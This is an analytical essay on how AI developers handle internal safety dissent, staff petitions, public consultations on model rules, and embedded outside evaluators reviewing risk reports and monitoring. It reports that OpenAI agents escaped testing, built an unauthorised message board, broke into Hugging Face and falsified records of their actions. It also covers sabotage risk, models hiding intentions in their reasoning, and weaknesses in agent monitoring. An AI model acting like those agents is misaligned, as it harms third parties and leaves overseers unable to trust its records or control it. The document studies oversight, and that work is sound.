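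OpenAI's own records probably contain better evidence. The dated text of its policies would show whether the rules were clear when Korbak spoke to METR, and Balesni's messages to his managers would show whether they knew what he was sharing. The most useful comparison would be with employees who mishandled similar information but had not criticised the company. If OpenAI only warned an engineer who sent an investor equally sensitive details, it would be hard to believe that it dismissed the researchers purely over confidentiality, but the case that it retaliated would be much weaker if it had dismissed the engineer too.

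What the three shared also matters, because detailed plans of OpenAI's infrastructure would justify a severe response more easily than a redacted summary of test results. OpenAI can't prove that material was sensitive by publishing it, and it may have legal reasons not to discuss former employees. But it could show the evidence to an independent investigator who reports to the board's safety committee. The investigator could say publicly whether the rules existed, whether the company applied them evenly and how serious the breaches were, without revealing secrets.

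Knowing why OpenAI dismissed the three wouldn't settle whether the dismissals silenced others, because even a justified dismissal can frighten colleagues who don't know the reason for it. To measure this effect, OpenAI could compare how often staff raised concerns or contacted approved evaluators before and after 1 October. A fall among safety staff but not among other employees would suggest that the dismissals had made safety staff more cautious. The number of concerns also depends on how many problems there are, so it would help to ask staff in an anonymous survey whether they had kept quiet about something they would previously have reported.

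When a company announces a dismissal for leaking without saying what leaked, outsiders are likely to guess, and to blame the person for whichever leak they remember. In 2024, The Decoder suggested that Aschenbrenner and Izmailov might have leaked news of Q*, an OpenAI project on reasoning, mainly because it was the only major recent leak and fitted their work. In 2026, people connected Korbak, Wang and Balesni with the Astra story in much the same way.

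The written rules that the researchers requested would help whichever reading is right. OpenAI could list what kinds of information each evaluator may see, name the people who can approve exceptions, and record the exceptions they approve. Employees could then cite the rules to show an investigator that they had complied, and could no longer excuse a violation by saying that the rules were unclear. The company would lose some flexibility in an emergency like the Hugging Face break-in, but a manager could approve an exception in a two-line message.

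### Concerns that never become cases

Outsiders hear about very few of the disagreements inside an AI developer. If a researcher tells a manager about a weak safeguard and the company fixes it within a week, journalists usually have nothing to report. The cases that become public are mostly ones in which the internal process failed, or someone thought it had, so they are a poor guide to how a company usually handles disagreements.

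Two companies can have the same number of public disputes over safety even if one handles staff concerns much better. Suppose staff at one company raise 200 safety concerns in a year. The company settles 190 to everyone's satisfaction, and two of the other ten become public disputes. At a second company, people are so afraid of their managers that they raise only 20 concerns. It settles ten, and two of the other ten become public disputes. Newspaper readers would see two disputes at each company, although the first settled 95% of the concerns raised and the second settled half. They also wouldn't know about the concerns that employees at the second company were too frightened to raise.

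The bias affects dismissals too. Aschenbrenner has explained his at length, while the public knows almost nothing about Izmailov's, which happened at the same time and for the same alleged reason. Someone who sold secrets to a rival would have little reason to publish an open letter about it, so the cases people discuss probably overrepresent employees with a good defence. But someone with a strong complaint may also keep quiet to protect a career or a settlement.

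Companies could correct much of this by publishing totals: how many safety concerns employees raised, how many led to a change, how long they took to resolve, and how often the person who raised the concern was satisfied with the result. Large developers already have to do part of this counting for the quarterly reports to directors that SB 53 requires. A low number of concerns could mean that the company is safe or that employees are afraid to speak up. The satisfaction figure would probably be the most informative, provided that someone other than the employees' manager asks them.

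## What staff petitions and public consultations have changed

Employees who are afraid to raise a concern alone may be willing to sign a petition about it. A company can't easily punish hundreds of signatories, and the signatures show each employee how many colleagues agree. Public consultations reach people with no connection to the company. Neither petitions nor consultations give participants the power to decide, so they can change a developer's strategy only if the people in charge are persuaded or the consequences of ignoring participants would be too serious.

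### The letter that brought back Sam Altman

On 17 November 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive and removed the company's president, Greg Brockman, as chairman. Brockman resigned the same day. By the following Monday, hundreds of employees had signed a letter threatening to quit unless the directors resigned and reinstated both men. About 95% of the staff eventually signed it, according to *OpenAI's president talks about the 5 chaotic days after Sam Altman's firing*. The Information's *OpenAI’s PR Challenge* lists Ilya Sutskever among the signatories, although he was one of the directors who had removed Altman. Altman returned within days, and Sutskever and two other directors lost their seats.

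There is strong evidence that the letter worked. Fortune (2023) reported that the threat of a mass departure ended the dispute, because OpenAI could not do without so many of its staff. Microsoft had made the threat credible by guaranteeing a job to anyone who wanted to leave. Investors were also pressing for Altman's return, as Fortune (2024) noted, but their investments would have been worth much less if the researchers had left.

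The letter gives some reason to doubt that wider participation would make AI safer. The board existed partly to check the chief executive, and the staff overruled it while knowing little about its reasons. The directors had said publicly that Altman was not consistently candid with them, but gave no details. If they had shared more of their evidence with employees, fewer might have signed, or the directors might have learned sooner that their case was unconvincing.

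### "Pacing the Frontier"

On 28 July 2026, employees of several developers published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools needed to slow automated AI development, but did not ask anyone to slow down yet. The list of signatories that akrolsmir (2026) copied that day in *Pacing the Frontier* had 1,134 entries, including 533 from Anthropic, 330 from OpenAI, 191 from Google and 62 from Meta. Almost a quarter were anonymous. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, reported that the total had passed 1,200 by the next day. The three researchers whom OpenAI later dismissed counted 394 signatories from their company.

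The signatories were a small share of each company's workforce. thezvi, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, quotes an estimate, based on LinkedIn's employee counts, that 9.8% of Anthropic's staff, 3.3% of OpenAI's and 1.9% of Google DeepMind's had signed by the first evening. But the signatories were unusually senior, and included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and OpenAI's chief scientist and chief research officer. Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed the statement, so it was hardly a protest against management.

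The organisers attracted so many people partly by asking for little. Someone could sign without believing that AI might cause human extinction, or that the time to slow down had come. thezvi considered this a good compromise between saying more and getting more signatures. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that warns of extinction from AI, objected that phrases such as "emerging risks" let readers think of recent hacking incidents when some signatories meant human extinction. His objection is fair, because a thousand signatures on a vague sentence give executives a good measure of how widespread the concern is, but little guidance on what to do about it.

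Some later events matched what the signatories wanted. Altman said developers might have to pace AI development to give society time to adapt, and in September Amodei published an essay calling for the same thing. But Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that the Hugging Face break-in had already shaken Altman and led OpenAI to pause some of its training. OpenAI had announced its role in the break-in a week before the statement appeared. Amodei had signed the statement, so he probably already held his view.

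The statement's clearest effect may have been on vocabulary. According to Korbak and colleagues, Jasmine Wang, one of the three dismissed researchers, coined the term "pacing", and the petition made it popular. The term let people support preparing for a slowdown without calling for a pause, which many of them opposed. By the autumn, Amodei was using it in the titles of his essays. Public debate about when to slow down is easier when executives can join it without seeming to want AI research to stop, but using the term doesn't commit them to slowing down.

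Earlier in 2026, nearly a thousand employees of Google and OpenAI had also signed a cross-company letter, "We Will Not Be Divided", according to TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter*. The Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk after it refused to let the military use its technology for domestic mass surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. The signatories urged their employers to resist similar pressure while both companies were reportedly negotiating to accept the arrangement Anthropic had rejected. Unlike "Pacing the Frontier", this letter asked employers to give up something specific, so its influence can be judged more directly by what they later agreed with the Pentagon.

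### A political donation and a change of policy

The best evidence of staff influence since 2023 concerns the $25 million that Brockman and his wife, Anna, gave to Leading the Future, a political group that supports candidates who favour light regulation of AI. The group expected another $25 million in early 2026. OpenAI employees criticised the donation as an attempt by the company's leaders to block regulation. In May they pressed Chris Lehane, who runs OpenAI's public policy work, about the company's links to the group.

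On 1 June, OpenAI published *Our views on AI policy and political advocacy* (2026), which stated that no outside political group represented the company. *How employees forced OpenAI’s president to back down* (Lovely, 2026) reports that the chief strategy officer had given employees a preview of the post. Ten days later, Brockman told staff on Slack that he felt "terrible" that the political group he had donated to had become such a distraction for employees, and that he had no plans to give more. *Greg Brockman backs out of a second $25m donation* (Stan, 2026) reports that the public learned of this only on 30 September.

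Brockman's message makes it likely that the staff's unhappiness contributed to the decision he announced in June. How much it contributed is unclear, because the second payment was already overdue before the May meeting. He may already have had doubts, or the criticism may have started earlier. A rival group, the Guardrails Alliance, credited pressure from inside and outside OpenAI, but it had an interest in saying so. OpenAI employees announced in July that they would give the Alliance more than $200,000, which was too late to explain Brockman's decision.

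The donation was also Brockman's own money, and the company's policy matters more. Curi reports that OpenAI backed a transparency bill in Illinois and, very late, a bill on independent auditing in California, after researchers had pushed it to work with lawmakers. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, Lehane (2026) announced support for four California bills, some of which OpenAI had previously declined to endorse. He gave a different explanation, saying that a recent jump in AI capabilities had led the company to reconsider.

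Both explanations could be true, since researchers see new capabilities first and are the people most likely to explain their significance to executives. A third possible explanation, which sources close to the companies gave Curi, is that executives now regard some regulation as inevitable and want to shape it. All four California bills had already passed the legislature when OpenAI endorsed them, so the endorsement could influence the governor's decision but not the votes. The evidence that staff caused this change is therefore only moderate. It would be stronger if OpenAI's records showed that researchers had asked for particular bills while executives still opposed them.

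### Whether to release some models at all

In November 2026, disagreements among staff extended to developers' most important strategic decisions. Mills (2026), in *AI employees sound alarm*, drew on more than two dozen sources who described debates at Anthropic and OpenAI over unreleased models much more powerful than the public ones. Many employees no longer believed these models could be released safely. Some wanted to keep future models for internal use, while others thought the companies should stop training new ones. Multiple employees said executives were out of touch with how severe the risks were.

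OpenAI replied that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow releases. Anthropic pointed to its delay in pretraining and said, "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe." Neither the companies nor the sources said that employees had caused these changes. The report provides good evidence that staff were debating release and training, but almost none that the debate changed a decision.

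In its reply, Anthropic also identifies a problem with the employees' more moderate proposal. A model that a company never releases can still escape its test environment, as OpenAI's agents did before they broke into Hugging Face. If staff persuade a company to keep its best models internal, they may reduce misuse by customers but make the remaining risks harder for outsiders to see. That would strengthen the case for letting employees and evaluators scrutinise internal use.

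### Where staff influence comes from

Staff are influential mainly because their skills are scarce. In 2025, competing developers offered top researchers pay packages worth hundreds of millions of dollars, and an OpenAI investor told Curi that chief executives must prioritise safety and accept regulation to keep such people. Researchers can have this influence without threatening to resign, because executives can guess which decisions would send them to a rival.

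Staff do not share this influence equally. In 2023, nearly all of OpenAI's staff threatened to leave at once, so every signature added to the pressure. In more ordinary disputes, the few people who know how to train the next model have much more leverage than a recruiter or an office manager, even if the recruiter is right. The threat to leave also works only if staff have somewhere better to go. Someone who thinks every developer is moving too fast can leave the industry, as some have done, but the company then loses a critic.

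Automation could weaken the staff's leverage. Lehane wrote that AI agents can already do some tasks that would take skilled researchers several days. As agents do more of the research, a company will need each researcher less, just as decisions about powerful models become more important. Formal arrangements, such as a guaranteed hearing before the board's safety committee, would last longer than influence that depends on a shortage of talent.

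### Objections to staff influence

American officials complain that developers switch between opposing and supporting the same proposal. One source close to the Trump administration told Curi that researchers had "neutered" OpenAI, which no longer acted as a leader on policy. Researchers also complicated Anthropic's attempts to reach an agreement with the Pentagon. The complaint is fair if a government negotiates with an executive whose promises the staff can undo. But a White House official praised OpenAI as a partner, and a company should change its position if its models become more dangerous. Executives could avoid some of the confusion by consulting their researchers before negotiations.

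Another objection to staff petitions is that employees own shares. In November 2023, OpenAI's employees were expecting to sell some of theirs in a deal that valued the company at about $86 billion, and Altman's dismissal put the deal at risk. Many may have signed the letter calling for his return out of loyalty or because they thought the board had behaved badly, but they also had a lot of money at stake. Owning shares also makes employees more credible when they ask for a slower release, because they are usually asking for something that could lower the value of those shares. A company should therefore give more weight to that request than to their enthusiasm for a launch, unless they are asking for a rule that would hurt competitors more than their own employer.

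These researchers are few, highly paid and unrepresentative of the people their models affect, and they have no more of a democratic mandate than the executives do. "Pacing the Frontier" addresses this problem by asking a government to act. One signatory, Jason Wolfe of OpenAI, argued that democratic processes should decide the pace of progress, and that they can't do so unless policymakers and the public have the information they need. On this view, employees have a good claim to warn others about the risks, but a much weaker claim to decide the response themselves.

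### Asking the public

Developers' public consultations have been more orderly than staff petitions. Their effects are easier to trace because the companies set out to change a particular document, but the changes have been small.

| | Anthropic, 2023 | OpenAI, 2025 | Microsoft, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who took part | About 1,000 American adults | About 1,000 people in 19 countries | Members of the public who chose to comment |
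| What they judged | Short rules for a chatbot, including rules they wrote | Four possible replies to each of several prompts | A draft code of conduct |
| Who decided what to change | Anthropic | OpenAI | Microsoft |
| Known effect | An experimental model, and later one new principle for Claude | Several changes to the Model Spec | Too early to tell |

Anthropic trains its Claude models partly on a constitution, a written list of principles. In an experiment called Collective Constitutional AI, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit, asked about 1,000 Americans to vote on possible principles and propose their own. Participants contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. The researchers combined the popular statements into a public constitution, about half of which overlapped with Anthropic's, and trained one model on each constitution.

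Huang, Siddarth and colleagues reported in *Collective Constitutional AI* (2024) that the two models did equally well on tests of language and mathematics, and that people found them equally helpful and harmless. The model trained on the public's principles showed less bias on a test covering nine social characteristics, such as age and disability. The public can therefore write usable rules without making a model less capable. The researchers also influenced the result, because they had to remove duplicate statements, reword others and choose a training method.

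When Anthropic released Claude 3 in 2024, it said it had added one principle from the public constitution experiment, in which a thousand people took part. The principle encourages respect for disability rights. The evidence that the experiment caused this change is about as good as it could be, since the company named it as the source. But the change was small, and Anthropic didn't adopt the public constitution as a whole.

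OpenAI's public consultation concerned its Model Spec, the document that describes how its models should behave. *Collective alignment* (2025) reports that each participant reviewed five to 20 prompts, ranked four replies to each, and explained their choices. Participants did not read the Model Spec. GPT-5 Thinking, a reasoning model, ranked the same replies according to the Model Spec and agreed with the participants about 80% of the time. They differed most over political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

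The 80% figure measures how often the model's rankings of replies agreed with participants', so it does not show that the public endorsed 80% of OpenAI's rules. If the company counted agreement for each pair of replies, a random ranking would have scored 50%. OpenAI also concedes that the model's training on human preferences probably influenced how it read the rules. The model may have agreed with participants because it had learned what people like, even where the Model Spec was unclear. Participants compared replies but did not have to weigh principles against each other, such as adults' freedom to read erotica against the safety of children.

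OpenAI used two methods to turn the disagreements into proposed changes. A reasoning model looked for patterns and tested new wording, and a researcher read the participants' reasons and drafted proposals. The researcher noticed that participants would want a model to recognise indirect signs of suicidal intent, which the automated method missed. Staff then adopted some proposals, postponed others, and rejected the rest on principle or as impractical. According to LLMBase's *OpenAI Collective Alignment Model Spec Update* (2025), the company updated its guidelines on political content. OpenAI never asked the participants whether the final wording reflected what they had meant.

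Microsoft's consultation is the newest of the three. In September 2026, it published a 37-page draft code. Revell (2026), in *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount*, says the code will guide Microsoft's models from 2027. Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft AI, told Reuters that the code was a constitution of sorts, according to *Microsoft Drafts Code Of Conduct To Keep Its AI Under Human Control* (2026). The draft puts human control above capability and requires models to accept being shut down. Microsoft AI's *Humanist AI Code of Conduct* presents the draft as a public consultation. Unlike OpenAI's participants, readers can criticise the rules themselves and notice what is missing. But people who choose to read 37 pages about AI are probably more interested in the subject than most, and some will work for competitors or campaign groups. Microsoft could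 show that it listened by publishing the main objections with its response to each.

### What companies don't ask

In all three exercises, a company asked people how its models should behave, but not whether it should build a more capable model, how much risk would be acceptable, or when to release the model. OpenAI wrote in its June 2026 statement that workers and the public should help shape the future of AI, which seems to include these questions.

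The difference is partly practical. Most people can say whether a reply about politics seems fair, but few can judge whether a test for dangerous biological knowledge was thorough. A release decision may also depend on confidential results and have to be made within days, whereas a code of conduct can wait for comments. Companies may also have a self-interested reason, since changing how a model discusses politics costs them little, while delaying the model's release by three months could lose them customers.

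The exercises exposed almost no secrets. OpenAI's participants saw ordinary prompts and replies, and the company later published the data. Microsoft's draft was public from the start, and "Pacing the Frontier" contained nothing useful to a spy. In the simple model from earlier, the loss from a leak is close to zero, so a company has no security reason to limit the number of participants. The staff disputes exposed somewhat more. Employees passed Slack messages to reporters and described unreleased models to Axios, but these were mostly embarrassing disclosures or broad descriptions.

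However, people who see no confidential evidence can't catch mistakes in it. A thousand members of the public would not have noticed that OpenAI's agents had rebuilt their message board. The public could still advise on standing rules for release. A developer could describe a hypothetical model that finds serious software flaws and ask whether it should go to everyone, to defenders first, or to nobody until the flaws are fixed. It could also ask how much delay people would accept for a given reduction in risk. Anthropic's promised policy on the pace of AI development, due in January 2027, would suit this kind of consultation.

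### Acceptance and the right to be heard

Companies often hope that consultation will make their decisions legitimate, which can mean either that people accept a decision or that everyone with a right to be heard got a fair hearing. A fair hearing doesn't guarantee acceptance, because a company can listen carefully to everyone and still make a decision that most of them hate. Acceptance doesn't require a fair hearing either, since a popular chief executive can win it without listening to anyone.

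Nobody has shown that these consultations increased acceptance. OpenAI measured whether people agreed with a model's rankings, not whether they trusted the company more. It could test acceptance by telling half of a random sample how it wrote the rules, then asking everyone in the sample whether they accept them. OpenAI worries that a heavily automated process may not provide enough legitimacy, because people find automated steps harder to understand. Consultation could backfire, since research on Open Strategy suggests that people whose contributions have no effect may become less willing to help.

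People's right to be heard depends on what is at stake for them. Users have a right to comment on how a chatbot treats them, and OpenAI's exercise partly respected that right. The company listened to people in many countries and explained why it didn't adopt every suggestion, but it chose the prompts and excluded anyone who couldn't read English. If a model might help cause a catastrophe, nearly everyone has a right to be heard about its release, including people who never use AI. A survey about political jokes or erotica can't give them a say in that decision, however representative the sample.

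Staff have a different claim, based on what they know and on their responsibility for what they build. Their letters can show executives that employees won't accept a decision, as OpenAI's board discovered in 2023, but they can't show that the public would accept it or give the public a hearing. A legislature can give the public a better hearing than a petition or survey can, because voters can replace its members and it can compel a company to answer. It would still need someone to tell it what is happening inside the companies.

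## Outside evaluators working inside the companies

Lawmakers could learn what is happening inside an AI developer from outsiders to whom the company has given access. Since 2025, a few independent testers have read developers' confidential material and published conclusions about it, on condition that the company could remove its secrets first. Embedded evaluators go further by working inside the company.

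### METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

In August 2025, Anthropic gave a small team at METR a draft report on sabotage, meaning harmful actions a model takes on its own that contribute to a later catastrophe. In the draft, Anthropic argued that the risk from its Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 models was very low. According to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), the team also saw a critique by Anthropic's own stress-testing team, sample data from alignment tests, and the evidence behind an earlier decision about how autonomous Opus 4 was.

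METR also sent Anthropic a list of assumptions its conclusions depended on, and asked the company to confirm each one. To check the answers, METR wanted to interview employees who hadn't seen them. Anthropic asked for volunteers, but METR had interviewed only one person by the time it published. That person's account broadly matched the company's, though a single interview is a weak check.

Anthropic revised parts of its report after METR asked for details about one of its answers. The company had first said that training put negligible pressure on its models' written reasoning, but when it investigated further, it found that the pressure may not have been negligible. Such pressure matters because a model that loses reward for revealing bad intentions may learn to hide them.

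Anthropic showed METR its planned redactions beside the original text and asked it to comment on them publicly. METR considered how much the company had removed, whether its reasons were sound, whether it had balanced its own interests fairly against the public's, and whether the missing text affected any disagreement between them. The redactions were small and covered things like how Anthropic filters training data, and METR thought they were justified. At METR's suggestion, the final report disclosed that Anthropic had privately shared an estimate of how much more computing power, adjusted for better methods, had gone into Opus 4. METR couldn't verify that estimate directly.

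In early 2026, Anthropic shared another unredacted sabotage report, on Claude Opus 4.6, and METR (2026) reviewed two versions of it. Anthropic had argued, mainly from a survey of 16 employees, that the risk from Opus 4.6 automating research was very low. METR's later and less favourable *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* notes that the lowest answer available on whether the model might replace an entry-level researcher within three months was "Unlikely", defined as under 50%. An employee who put the chance at 40% would therefore have given the same answer as one who put it at 1%. METR agreed that the risk was very low, but only because of other evidence, including its own tests.

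Anthropic had also written that none of the 16 believed the model met the threshold. Five had initially given answers that suggested more risk, and the company had followed up to clarify. METR learned from private correspondence that one of the five had never directly answered the question, which readers could not have discovered from the risk report alone. METR called the claim inaccurate and expected Anthropic to correct it.

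Anthropic redacted nothing from that review, but it could have vetoed all of it. METR said it wanted future agreements to allow only redactions. In another exercise that spring, several developers showed METR their most capable internal models and described how they monitored them, so METR could compare developers in a way that no developer's own staff could. METR wrote a private report for each company, according to its public *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, and the companies then approved any non-public information that went into the public one.

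### Six days at OpenAI

After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, two METR staff members and Redwood Research's chief scientist spent a total of six days at OpenAI's offices. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that about 1,200 agents had sent more than 70,000 messages and files on their unauthorised message board, and that about 700 had joined the attack. OpenAI gave the three investigators over a thousand unredacted transcripts. In about 7% of the transcripts they evaluated, agents had falsified part of the record of their actions. The falsification was small in scale but worrying, because people investigating an incident rely on such records.

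Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI asked the investigators to look only at events between 7 and 13 July. That excluded the earlier incidents in training and the company's own response. The investigators therefore couldn't examine why the warning signs of late May didn't reach the people who restarted the tests, which may be what other developers would find most useful to know.

Critics complained that OpenAI had set very restrictive terms and then taken credit for an independent investigation. One critic wanted a neutral body with the kind of access that US plane-crash investigators have. OpenAI could redact any non-public information except a general description of the scope and terms, and Wijk and colleagues changed some of their emphasis and tone after its feedback. They took no payment, however, and stated that OpenAI had redacted nothing important to their conclusions except where they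 noted it. They called the exercise an excellent precedent.

According to The Decoder, METR says a more thorough investigation would require investigators to be able to run every model involved, reconstruct the incident from complete records, interview staff, and search training data to see how often similar behaviour had occurred. Six days was enough to learn a lot about what the agents did, but it would take much longer to learn why training had produced agents that would act that way.

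### What the companies pledged and what they agreed

In his September essay, Amodei committed Anthropic to giving embedded evaluators ongoing, "employee-like" access (quoted in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges, 2026). The evaluators would check whether the company kept its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess how it trained its models. On 12 September, Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same, according to *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026).

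Both companies also signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) describes as a pledge to partner with independent external auditors or evaluators. This is much weaker than a promise of employee-like access, since a company could arguably keep it by letting one outside group test a finished model.

On 15 October, Anthropic announced that six METR researchers had started work under the new arrangement. Сизов (2026), in *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників*, reports the main terms. On 16 November, OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations. Apollo Research is sending six people for four months. Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, begins a six-week pilot in early December. METR will study OpenAI's largest run so far of reinforcement learning, in which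 a model learns from rewards. Goodfire, an interpretability company, will help OpenAI's researchers see what happens inside models during training.

| Agreement | Scope | Site and systems | Access to staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Models, incidents, safety practices and risk management | Anthropic's offices and laptops, with tools similar to those its own risk staff use | Anthropic encourages staff to talk to METR as they would to colleagues |
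| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Whether models covertly work against their developer, and whether OpenAI would notice | On site, with selected models, training data and monitoring records | Researchers who can explain the material |
| Transluce at OpenAI | How well OpenAI's own alignment tests work | On site, with a handful of models, selected tests and many transcripts | Discussions with responsible staff, as the work requires |
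| METR at OpenAI | Misbehaviour in one training run, including any that OpenAI's monitors missed | On site, with snapshots and records from that run | Discussions with responsible staff, as the work requires |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | Monitoring and debugging training runs | On site, using Goodfire's own platform | Works mainly for OpenAI's researchers |

The terms on publication and independence also differ.

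| Agreement | Redaction rights | Publication delay | Payment | Conflicts of interest | Dispute resolution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Narrow categories set in advance, with no veto | Unclear | None, under METR's standard policy | Anthropic says evaluators should hold no equity in it | METR can say publicly whether a redaction was justified |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Confidential information, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable | OpenAI can ask for one | Unclear | Disclosure and a cooling-off period | OpenAI's procedure for all four |
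| Transluce at OpenAI | Any non-public information, and all results on internal-only models | OpenAI can ask for one | None, though OpenAI covers computing and equipment | OpenAI also vets the staff | OpenAI executives, then the board's safety committee |
| METR at OpenAI | Confidential information | OpenAI can ask for one | None, under METR's standard policy | Disclosure and a cooling-off period | OpenAI's procedure for all four |
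| Goodfire at OpenAI | Confidential information | OpenAI can ask for one | Unclear | As for the others, but OpenAI reportedly considered buying the company | OpenAI's procedure for all four |

Anthropic's agreement comes close to Amodei's pledge, at least on paper, but OpenAI's agreements fall short of Altman's. Transluce says in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* that its access is not comparable to an employee's. It can request more, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Transluce will publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused. Mowshowitz thinks OpenAI has plausibly kept its promise under the accord, but worries that it cited the accord without mentioning Altman's pledge because it was retreating from that stronger commitment.

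Even so, OpenAI lets outside testers disclose much more than it did a year ago. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) includes excerpts from its contracts with outside testers. Testers needed the company's written approval before publishing anything, and one excerpt treated even the terms of the contract as confidential. Under those terms, a tester would have needed OpenAI's approval to publish a list of refused requests, as Transluce plans to do.

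### One finding on its way to publication

Under terms that Mowshowitz quotes, Apollo Research can use information from conversations with OpenAI staff only if OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. Suppose an OpenAI engineer tells an Apollo evaluator that the company's monitoring failed to cover one team's AI agents for two weeks. Apollo can't publish this on the engineer's word alone. The monitoring records might show the gap, but Apollo would have to ask for them if they fall outside the access that it and OpenAI agreed on.

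This rule has a reasonable purpose, because engineers can misremember or guess about another team's work. But it also lets OpenAI keep a true statement out of the report if the only proof is an employee's memory. Asking for attestation could also expose the engineer, since managers may work out who knew about the gap. Staff have reason to be careful after Korbak attributed his dismissal to his contact with METR. An evaluator could partly protect the engineer by requesting records for every team without mentioning the conversation.

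If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo can say so and explain how this limits its conclusions. If OpenAI confirms the gap, Apollo writes it up and OpenAI reviews the draft. OpenAI might ask Apollo to remove the team's name and any details of how the monitoring works, and to delay publication while engineers close the gap. OpenAI can't demand a redaction just because the finding is embarrassing.

OpenAI and an evaluator might disagree about whether a detail is confidential. Transluce can take such disputes to its contact at OpenAI, then to executives and the board's Safety and Security Committee, or go directly to the committee. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* includes a dispute procedure for all four organisations. Apollo might eventually report that OpenAI's monitoring had not covered some of its agents for two weeks, that the company had since fixed this, and that the public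 version left out some of the evidence. Such a report would tell the public something important about OpenAI without giving an attacker much useful information.

### Why it helps to describe what is missing

A company that can redact an evaluator's report will be tempted to remove whatever makes it look bad. If the evaluator can describe the redactions, removing that evidence also makes the company look bad, so it has a reason to redact only real secrets.

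The strength of this effect depends on what the evaluator may say. Suppose readers think there is a 20% chance that a developer has a serious safety problem. Suppose also that developers with a serious problem redact most of the important evidence 80% of the time, and that other developers do so 40% of the time to protect trade secrets. Learning that a developer redacted most of this evidence should raise readers' estimate to 33%. Now suppose the evaluator can also say whether the redactions were justified, and would call them unjustified in 60% of the serious cases but only 5% of the others. If the evaluator calls them unjustified, readers' estimate should rise from 33% to 86%. METR has the right to say this about redactions at Anthropic. Apollo can explain how redactions affect its conclusions and readers' ability to assess them, which is useful but weaker if it can't also say that a redaction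 was unjustified.

In November 2026, METR published a study of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Anthropic could redact any non-public information from it, a broader right than in the October agreement. According to the study, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it wanted to avoid helping other developers move faster. METR could still publish its overall conclusions about risk, and it included a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss.

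Readers therefore know how much they have to take on trust, but they still cannot check the redacted evidence themselves. METR wrote that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that its researchers and Anthropic's were very uncertain about it. Other experts might have read it differently. METR also found some redactions hard to describe without revealing the information they protected, so the right to describe them is least useful where the evidence is most sensitive.

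### What outsiders caught

The correction about training pressure in 2025 is the clearest case of METR finding something that Anthropic had missed. Anthropic had access to all the relevant facts but still gave METR the wrong impression, apparently because nobody had looked closely enough. METR's questions also improved the report in other ways. An earlier version of METR's review listed six significant problems, but the published version listed three, partly because Anthropic had fixed some of them.

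Outsiders also found weaknesses in the systems that companies use to monitor their own AI agents. Rein found some during three weeks at Anthropic in early 2026. In October, METR announced that one of its employees and one from Redwood Research had spent three weeks testing OpenAI's monitoring and had discovered several new vulnerabilities. At both companies, large security and safety teams had missed weaknesses that one or two outsiders found in three weeks.

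These results don't prove that outsiders are better at finding problems. The testers had three weeks to do nothing but look for weaknesses, and a developer's own engineers might have found as many if their managers had given them the same time. Outsiders do have an advantage, because the company can't move them to a product launch halfway through and knows they will publish something at the end. It is harder to say what the Hugging Face investigation caught, because OpenAI was investigating at the same time and drew partly on the outsiders' work in its own report.

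Evaluators who can talk to many teams could also uncover a hidden profile by connecting warnings from different teams. METR's researchers at Anthropic have a good chance of doing this. OpenAI's evaluators each study a different part of the company, so unless they can share findings, they could miss a problem that shows only when those findings are combined. Anthropic allowed an exchange between evaluators in 2025, when it let METR discuss an early version of Opus 4 with Apollo Research.

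### Critics' objections and OpenAI's reasons

Gyges argued in September that METR could not be a meaningful check on Anthropic because it was too close to the company, it had too few staff, and Anthropic could revoke any authority it had. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of them. Gyges thinks the rules for financial auditors would probably require METR to withdraw.

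METR has some financial independence. It said in August that it had raised commitments of about $71 million in six months, and its standard policy is to take no payment for independent assessments. But it accepts free use of developers' models and can't do this work without the developers' cooperation. An evaluator that wants to be invited back may soften its criticism without noticing. METR's published review criticized the employee survey, which is some evidence that it hasn't done this, although the review still agreed with Anthropic about the overall risk.

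The objection about authority is harder to answer. Anthropic compares its arrangement to having bank examiners work inside the largest banks. But those examiners represent a regulator with legal power over the bank, and the bank can't remove them.

Critics of OpenAI's agreements have focused on access. Mowshowitz welcomed the choice of evaluators but thought Goodfire's role looked a lot like contract work, and reported that former OpenAI safety researchers found the conditions unacceptable. In late September, Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) had argued that meaningful testing required access equivalent to an employee's. Less than two months later, Apollo accepted narrower access. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) acknowledges this in its title and describes the right to explain the limits of Apollo's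 work as essential.

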